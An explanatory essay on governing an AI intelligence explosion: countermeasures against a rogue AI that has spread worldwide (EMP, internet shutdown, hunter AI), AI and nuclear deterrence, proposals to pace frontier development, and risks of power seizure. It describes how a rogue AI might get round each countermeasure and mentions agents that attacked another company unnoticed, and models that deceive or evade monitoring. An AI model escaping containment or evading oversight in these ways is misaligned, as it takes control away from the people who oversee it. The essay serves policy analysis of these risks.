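In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only methods that might work worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help, which rules out local power cuts. He also excludes strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be hard to carry out globally. That leaves electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

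A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground creates a brief, very strong electric field below. The field produces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, and the voltage can destroy electronics. The standard figure for the peak field is 50,000 volts per metre. A piece of metal one centimetre long would therefore pick up:

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

That could be enough to ruin a small component. Longer wires pick up more, so devices on long cables are more vulnerable. Above a certain size, a larger bomb hardly increases the peak.

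A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, which would reduce the 500 volts to 50. Brick and concrete weaken it less, but still noticeably. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity, which would stop part of the pulse. Vermeer thinks the construction of large data centres, which would be the main targets, may shield them especially well. He doubts that anyone could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Old tests provide a little evidence. In 1962 an American bomb that exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some 300 street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, but most of Hawaii's lights stayed on.

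One warhead can also cover only a limited area. To produce the peak field on the ground, it has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up. The pulse may then reach more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half of the peak. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations.

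He also gives an extreme example in which the attack has to cover 10% of the world's land. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so:

150,000,000 × 0.1 = 15,000,000 square kilometres

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations

The true number would be somewhat higher, because the areas would have to overlap to leave no gaps. Covering all the world's land would take at least 1,500. The United States has a few thousand warheads, but it would also need suitable designs and enough missiles to carry the warheads. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere has to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

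Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to be true for the plan to make sense: the pulse damages the AI's hardware badly enough, the United States has the right weapons, the attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight it, and other nuclear powers don't retaliate.

The third assumption is doubtful because a slower part of the pulse can wreck power lines and transformers. That might deprive the AI of electricity even if its chips survived, but it would also cut off hospitals, water pumps and the people trying to stop the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people might end up in a worse position than before. The fourth is doubtful because the launch would look like the start of a nuclear war, and Russia and China would have minutes to decide whether to believe an American explanation. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely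 that all four assumptions would hold. Vermeer also thinks that if people knew where the AI's computers were, cutting the power to them would probably be better.

### Shutting down the internet

The goal of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and to keep its existing copies from working together. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to achieve something similar.

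One way to disable the internet would be to stop its networks from sharing routes. The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. A small number of very large networks form the backbone. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a full list of these backbone networks, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change.

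Another option is to attack the domain name system, which translates memorable names into the numerical addresses computers use. Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the system, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. If the attack succeeded, most lookups would keep working at first, because many other computers store recent answers, but would fail after about a day.

The last way is to cut physical connections. More than 1,500 exchange points join networks together, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. The cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents. Disabling every exchange point and cable would be practically impossible. But a few exchange points handle a disproportionate share of traffic, so Vermeer thinks disabling the largest 10 to 20, along with key groups of cables, could disrupt a large majority of traffic.

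| Method | What the United States would need | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Control of nearly all the backbone networks, most of them probably foreign | Setting up routes through smaller or private networks |
| Disabling the name system | Control of 12 operators, nine of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Using numerical addresses, which it could store in advance |
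| Cutting exchange points and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private cables and connections within each country |

Vermeer considers the name system the easiest of these targets, because all the operators are in the United States or friendly countries. It may also be the least useful to attack, since people need names much more than software does. A physical cut would be harder for an AI to get around, but far more people would have to agree to it.

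Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Every copy would keep running wherever it had power and chips, and people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate. Banks, traffic systems and many water and electricity companies also depend on the internet, so a long shutdown would do enormous damage. The time gained would depend on what the AI still needed. Isolation would badly hinder an AI that was using many small groups of computers together, or that had to pay people and order materials, but would hinder one that already had factories and robots in one place much less.

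### AI against AI

The third method is to release other software that competes with the AI or deletes it. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, suggested "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and tie up processors with useless calculations, leaving less compute for the rogue AI. The vermin would have to adapt faster than the AI could remove them. People would also want a way to turn them off afterwards, but the AI might find that switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats the switch as desirable but optional.

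A "hunter/killer AI" would instead search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to be good at breaking into computers, beat an opponent that was fighting back, and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements might be incompatible, because limits that kept the hunter obedient could make it slower and less inventive than the AI it was chasing.

The hunter would have one large advantage, because a government could give it whole data centres to run on, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal compute from scattered, defended machines. This would help only if more compute makes an AI better at this kind of fight, which Vermeer assumes but does not show. The AISI test gives some support for his other assumption, that people facing a rogue AI with strong hacking abilities would have similar abilities themselves. When he wrote the paper in November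 2025, no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network.

Vermeer rates these tools as relatively more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though they hardly exist yet. He also suggests combining methods, for example using a hunter first and then restricting the internet to stop the surviving copies from spreading again. The order matters because the hunter and the vermin need the same network as their target, so shutting it down too early would protect the copies that the hunter had not yet reached.

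He concludes that present methods are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread around the world, so people should concentrate on preventing that spread and on making plans with other countries beforehand. He is considering a very hard case, in which the AI can keep its hardware running without people and the American government acts alone and in a hurry. An AI that still relied on human technicians and on chips belonging to a few companies would be easier to stop, especially if several governments shut down their own data centres together. But the governments might not agree to do so in time.

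### A state with nuclear weapons

Governments could also use nuclear weapons to deter a country that has a superintelligence, even if they couldn't destroy the AI itself. Suppose the AI designs the country's weapons and plans its strategy, while a weaker rival has only today's nuclear missiles. The rival can still threaten the country's cities. This deters an attack as long as the rival has a "secure second strike", meaning that enough of its weapons would survive any surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Such deterrence works on governments because they have something to lose. It would do little against a rogue AI that had no country and did not care what happened to any country.

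Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons and could decide its rivals' fate. A strategic monopoly is close to a decisive strategic advantage, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a large enough lead in AI to produce. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

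Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are much more doubtful. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways to remove a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down any missiles that survived.

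Missile submarines would be the hardest weapons for an AI to find and destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and they are so quiet that submarines sometimes collide with each other. An AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and send underwater drones to follow the submarines. But it would need an enormous number of drones, and the other side could interfere with them or mislead them with recordings of submarine noise. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. Winter-Levy thinks AI could narrow the search for these considerably, since governments already have more satellite data than people can examine. The defenders could respond with cheap methods such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving.

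**Cutting communications.** Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help cut communications, and also the hardest to assess. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

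**Shooting down the missiles.** A defender has less than 30 minutes to find and hit perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. The attacker can add decoys that cost much less than the interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. An enemy could also avoid missile defences by smuggling a bomb into a port.

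### Why the attacker needs near-certainty

The attack has to work almost perfectly, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 50 missile trucks, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently. The chance of destroying all 60 is:

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker would need a 99.8% chance against each. It would still run a one in ten risk of losing some of its cities. The real chances would not be independent, because a new sensor that found one submarine might find them all, or the same trick might fool it everywhere. That makes total success more likely than it would be if the chances were independent, but it also makes it harder to know beforehand whether the sensor will work or be fooled.

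The attacker can't rehearse either. It can follow one submarine for a week, but it can't test an attack on every submarine, truck, silo and command post at the same time. It can't try its malware on the enemy's real nuclear network, because that might look like the start of a war. The accuracy of its simulations depends on how much it knows about systems that the enemy works hard to keep secret. Luuk's point about experiments applies here too. A superintelligence might form an excellent hypothesis about where the submarines were, but could test that hypothesis fully only by attacking.

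A human leader would also have to believe the AI. Lalwani asks whether an American president would accept without question that an AI knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A cautious president would probably want evidence that nobody could provide. That caution would offer no protection if the state had handed the decision to the AI, or if the AI could persuade a president to be more confident than the evidence justified.

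AI could also make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Geist's view that AI may be more useful for military deception than for seeing everything on the battlefield. If so, it would help the side that needs to hide a few submarines and trucks.

### What an AI lead could change

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a rival has always been possible in principle but too expensive. In its example, a new nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leading country might make interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, which would make missiles cheaper to stop than to build.

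Pimpale describes what the leading country could build with such savings. Radar satellites might detect the faint wakes of moving submarines, and lasers might reach submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors could wait in orbit for any missiles that escaped. More accurate warheads could be much smaller, which might reduce fallout deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. He thinks this would weaken the moral objections that have helped prevent such an attack.

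He forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The example requires a hundredfold cut, but a tenfold cut would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same cost as the missile.

Even the tenfold figure is hard to get from his evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold drop, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale has some reason to expect savings there. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But rockets also need metal, fuel, test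 sites and welders, and he does not assume better robots.

Comparing missiles with interceptors also leaves out the defender's cheapest measures. A rival does not need a new missile for every interceptor if it can use decoys, drive its missile trucks into tunnels or keep a few bombs near foreign ports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the international relations scholar James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralize a rival's weapons, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

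Much depends on how quickly new threats appear. Countries have historically had time to protect their weapons from each one, but the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that AI could take away that time by compressing decades of military research into a much shorter period. Major weapons systems now change very slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class submarine, which workers began building in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If a rival found a way to track such submarines in 2028, the United States could not redesign its fleet in a year.

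Slow construction would hold back the attacker as well. Tens of thousands of interceptors, a large network of satellites and fleets of underwater drones would need factories and launches that other countries could watch. An attacker whose industry doubled every year would give its rivals several years to see what it was doing, and they could put up netting and decoys in much less time. Hacking is the main exception, since an AI could develop the tools on computers it already had and its rivals might see nothing. The models in AISI's test did original security research to break into a network, but it was far smaller and less varied than a nuclear command system, which in the United States has more than 150 parts. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change her view of deterrence.

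Fear of an attack could be dangerous even if the attack would fail. A country that thought it was about to lose its deterrent could build more weapons, or prepare to launch on a warning from its sensors, before anyone had confirmed the attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that governments less sure they could retaliate after a nuclear strike are more likely to use AI in risky ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

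A frightened government might also attack its rival's data centres, which are much easier to find than submarines. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China and the United States would normally be unlikely to risk nuclear war over computing that seemed harmless, but either might if it saw its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

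## Strategy for a fast, managed takeoff

Governments would have less reason to threaten one another over an intelligence explosion if someone could control its speed. An AI that needs chips, electricity, laboratories and permits can advance only as fast as the people who control them allow. Those people could provide these in stages and study the results before each new stage.

Chips are the most obvious input to control, because five American companies own most of them and very few factories can make more. But refusing to sell a developer new chips would hardly slow the software loop, in which AI improves AI on chips the developer already has. Whoever manages the takeoff would therefore have to control how developers use their existing chips, which is much harder to see from outside than a chip delivery.

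The managers of a fast takeoff would need to know how capable the newest models are, including those used only internally, and how much of each developer's research the models do. Someone would need the authority to act on this information before it was out of date. If a developer trained a new model every three months, a committee that met twice a year would have two new models to review at each meeting, and the first might already have helped to build the second. The managers would also need a penalty, such as revoking a developer's licence or cutting off its electricity, that the developer feared more than a delay of a few months.

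Owning the chips is not enough to stop an AI if nobody notices what it is doing. OpenAI could presumably have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in the summer of 2026 if its staff had realised in time. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two members of Congress have cited the attack as an example of how AI can launch a cyberattack without people noticing or intervening.

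### An agreement among companies

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even an AI with perfectly human values if nobody could understand it.

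OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar care. Suppose a company values waiting together with its rival at 10, waiting alone at 0, and racing at 6 whatever the rival does. It should wait only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to wait, because a 60% chance of 10 is worth 6. Companies that would all prefer to slow down might race because they cannot see what the others are doing.

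OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to make progress visible. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely options. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee quoted by thezvi thinks loss tracks progress better than chip counts do, because much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using chips more efficiently.

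Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that a limit could be based on loss, which measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, which can make it much more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by Epoch AI.

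| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. And if a limit applied only to the first stage, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that does things nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

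Kaplan would add measures of how capable models are after all their training, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. His objections to a limit on loss alone seem right, but OpenAI had already proposed combining loss with other tests. Using several measures would make cheating harder but would also give companies more to argue about.

A more basic problem is that Altman and Brockman do not say where the agreement's first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. OpenAI calculates its loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it often forbids rivals to agree to produce less. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September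 2026) acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

### A waiting period in law

By November, Amodei wanted Congress to make the rules compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring frontier developers to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing, and give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could also block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and an expert agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei has not proposed values for these thresholds.

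The most specific part of the plan is a speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, a developer could not use it to make future models more capable, but could use it for safety research. The agency could lengthen this wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

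Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is obeying such a rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its next model, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Resident evaluators could check both, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He supports compulsory risk reports but worries that a company could satisfy the rules on paper without becoming safer.

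Other critics expect regulatory capture, in which companies end up controlling the rules meant to regulate them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that established companies would write rules that only companies with many lawyers could meet, which would keep newcomers out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about making the officials who could switch it off trustworthy.

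The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. An audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, which favours the large one. But the law would exempt companies that are not at the frontier, and the waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. The danger of capture seems greater with the capability thresholds, since an agency would have to set them and would get much of its technical advice from the companies.

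Congress has other proposals to consider. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Democratic congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would not require a new decision for every model, but someone would still have to decide when an AI had become too powerful.

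### Eight generations or four

Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to train and helps to build the next. Without a wait, a developer completes a model every three months:

24 / 3 = 8 generations in two years

Now suppose the developer must wait 75 days, or about two and a half months, after finishing each model before starting work on its successor. The first model is ready after 3 months and each later one takes another 5.5, so the fourth is ready after 19.5 months and is the last to fit into two years. The eighth is ready after 41.5 months instead of 24. If each generation were twice as good at research as the last, the developer would have a 16-fold improvement after two years with the wait, compared with 256-fold without it.

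The wait would matter even more if training became much faster. If a new model took only a week, 104 generations would fit into two years without the wait but only nine with it. The wait sets a minimum time for each cycle, and Ord showed that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless cycles keep getting shorter.

But the example assumes that all research stops during the wait, and Amodei's rule would not require that. Researchers could begin the next model immediately with help from the last model that had finished waiting. They might still train eight models in two years, each somewhat less improved than it would have been. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the project's own estimates:

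| Length of the wait | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI does nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Lifland's estimates are medians of wide ranges. He also estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues.

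The wait delays research only a little because the older model is only slightly worse than the new one. If models improved very quickly, the wait would slow research much more, as it should to keep a fast takeoff under control. For example, a developer that trained a new model every week would have to rely on one at least 75 days old, which could be ten generations behind.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

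### Using the extra time

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about AIs that could. Current models can do both, and researchers can study why.

During a 75-day wait, researchers could look for hidden goals in a new model, check whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test, and fix the training environments where it learned bad habits. Security staff could make the model harder to steal. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Programmers outside the company could use the model to repair their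 software before criminals had anything as good. Installing Buterin's air filters would take longer than one wait, but several waits would help.

How useful a wait is depends partly on which tasks are slow. AI may need only a few hours to check a model's code, but finding out whether people come to trust a model too much after using it for two months takes two months. A short wait would be enough for most work of the first kind but not the second. It would help little with either if the developer's best safety researchers spent it preparing the next model.

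A delay of 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Lifland favours limiting the computing power that developers may use for AI research. This would work well if large experiments are the bottleneck, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, but less well if small ones are enough. Amodei prefers limits on capability, which are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure. Regulators would also have to set any limit on computing power carefully. According to IT之家, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, so a threshold at that level would have missed them.

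### Threats between states

An American law would not bind a foreign government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a way to restrain states without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tries to build a superintelligence might succeed and dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of the AI, which could kill everyone. Both possibilities give its rivals a reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

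The sabotage might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If the project continued, rivals could attack its power supply and eventually bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each response, to build large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections that show whether a project is harmless.

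MAIM has one clear advantage over an agreement among companies: it doesn't require trust. But rivals have to notice a dangerous project in time. A data centre running an intelligence explosion may look much the same from a satellite as one serving customers. The public learned how sharply OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling only when the company published its figures in November. Foreign spies may have known sooner, but they would still have had to decide whether the change was dangerous, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much weight to give the same measurement.

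False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are attempts at domination, and spies identify 90% of those but wrongly accuse 5% of the harmless ones. They would accuse 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of their accusations would be wrong. If their government attacked every project they accused, most of its targets would be harmless.

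Any attack could also escalate. Mild sabotage probably would not start a war, but it might not deter anyone either, because a developer that loses two weeks of training can restart from a saved copy. Bombing does more lasting damage because chips are hard to replace, but a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate. A government that expected to be bombed might hide its data centres underground, which would make them harder to inspect, or hurry to finish its AI before an attack.

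A supporter of MAIM could reply that nuclear deterrence has also survived much uncertainty, and that a government whose data centres look threatening has good reason to let its rivals inspect them. That seems plausible while the rivals are about equal and progress takes months. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM requires rivals to interrupt a project before it succeeds. Their threats may be worthless if they notice the project a week too late.

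### A century in a decade

People might need a slower takeoff even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, presents a thought experiment in which a century of technological progress happens in ten years. At ten times its historical speed, the three-year Manhattan Project would have taken less than four months. President Kennedy and his advisers would have had about 31 hours to deal with the Cuban missile crisis instead of 13 days.

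Institutions would not speed up by the same factor. After the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, governments took 23 years to open the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and by then four more countries had tested nuclear weapons. If the technology had advanced ten times as fast while diplomacy moved at its actual pace, all four would have had the bomb within about two years, roughly 21 years before the treaty opened.

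Obedient AI would help its owners get whatever they wanted, including new weapons, better surveillance and control of resources in space. Forethought argues that people cannot leave all the resulting problems for a superintelligence to solve, because some of the most important decisions, such as who controls it, would be made before anyone could ask its advice.

AI could make institutions faster too, by drafting laws, predicting their effects, and finding compromises that negotiators had missed. Forethought wants people to start using it this way early. But public hearings are slow partly because the public has to understand the proposal and make up its mind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. After the leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown in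 mid-September, for example, the House of Representatives had only that week to act before a break until after the November elections, according to WLRN.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring a takeoff's speed by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year. A century of progress in a decade is a speed of ten. Slowing the takeoff to a speed of three would spread that progress over 33 years, giving Americans about eight presidential elections in which to react instead of two or three.

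### If the managers seize power

The people who set the pace of AI development could use that position to take power. For example, the head of an American pacing agency could order one company to stop training a model, citing secret evidence of danger, while a company run by a political ally continues. Nobody outside the agency could tell whether the evidence was genuine, and within a year the ally might have the only AI of its kind.

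Waiting also leaves only a few people with access to the strongest models. Amodei's rule would limit what a developer could do with a new model, but the developer would still have it. Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse, so for a time only its own staff and a few others may be able to use them. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it would be dangerous if the people with access were planning a coup, since the model could give them help with hacking, propaganda and strategy that nobody else could match.

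Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. A leader with obedient AIs to run the drones, police cameras and ministries would need far fewer people, and perfect obedience would make that leader stronger. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two likely results of a poorly controlled intelligence explosion are the end of the world and a permanent "techno-oligarchy". A well-controlled one could also lead to oligarchy if the wrong people controlled it.

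AI companies say they recognise the danger. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* states that a future in which many people share power is safer. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman worries a handful of companies or people could control AI and nobody else would have a say. But OpenAI is one of those companies, so his assurances matter less than whether anybody could stop the company.

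Dividing the authority would help, because controlling one person would no longer be enough, as it was for Pizarro once he had captured the Inca emperor. Suppose five independent bodies, such as a court, a congressional committee and three panels of experts, must all approve each major step. If each had a 30% chance of being fooled by a plan to seize power, all five would be fooled only about 0.2% of the time. But if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless step, 41% of harmless steps would be blocked. These figures also assume that the bodies are independent, which they would not really be if one president appointed them all or if they all relied on the same AI for advice.

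Keeping several developers at a similar level would also prevent any one from becoming too powerful, and OpenAI says it wants a competitive industry. But two developers are easier to monitor than twenty, and an agreement among twenty is more likely to break down. Pacing AI and spreading power are therefore partly in conflict. A reasonable compromise might be to let many bodies stop a training run without letting any of them keep the results for itself.

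### The price of waiting

Amodei has a personal reason to care about delay because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and a 60-day waiting period postponed that by 126 days, about seven million people would die who might otherwise have lived.

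Seven million is slightly less than 0.1% of the world's population. So in a simple count of lives, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone by about 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is small compared with the risk many AI researchers see, but nobody can measure such a reduction, and the delay might achieve nothing if developers used the time badly. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for waiting.

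The true loss from a pause is probably smaller, because people have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that even if frontier development stopped today, current systems could support years of innovation and growth, as long as companies kept building data centres. Medicine might lose little from a pause in training stronger models if doctors and biologists were still learning to use existing ones.

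Managers also would not have to slow everything down. They could wait between AI models without delaying the approval of a drug that an earlier model designed, and slow drug approval does not stop AI from improving itself. The case for keeping social constraints slow is strongest where a mistake would be permanent, such as letting a new model build its own successor or putting one in charge of weapons, and weakest where delay only keeps a well-tested product from people who need it. Courts, elections and public hearings are slow because they let many people object, and a leader who wanted to seize power would have reason to call them too slow.

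Delay also helps rivals who do not wait. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six months to a year. A delay of 126 days would use up more than two-thirds of a six-month lead. An American law could make every American company wait, but not Chinese ones. Amodei therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he wants to extend that lead with tighter controls on chip exports.

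In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but she found that in practice it seemed to be the further the better. One way to get further ahead is to let AI improve itself faster, which is what pacing should prevent. The United States may never slow down if it keeps trying to get far enough ahead first.

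Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so China would have to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Semafor compares this group's plan for cooperation to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

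Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei has never said whether he would support one that included every country. If Amodei would, he and Lifland disagree mainly about whether China would agree and whether anyone could catch it cheating. If he would not, they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how soon people could learn to make it safe, and even perfect tracking of every chip in China would not settle that disagreement.

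## Strategy for a rapid, unmanaged takeoff

If the United States and China never reached an agreement, and neither could restrain its own developers, nobody would decide how fast AI advanced. A waiting period would slow only the companies that chose to observe it. The only other delays would come from obstacles the AI faced, such as machines that take months to build and people who refuse to sell, sign or help.

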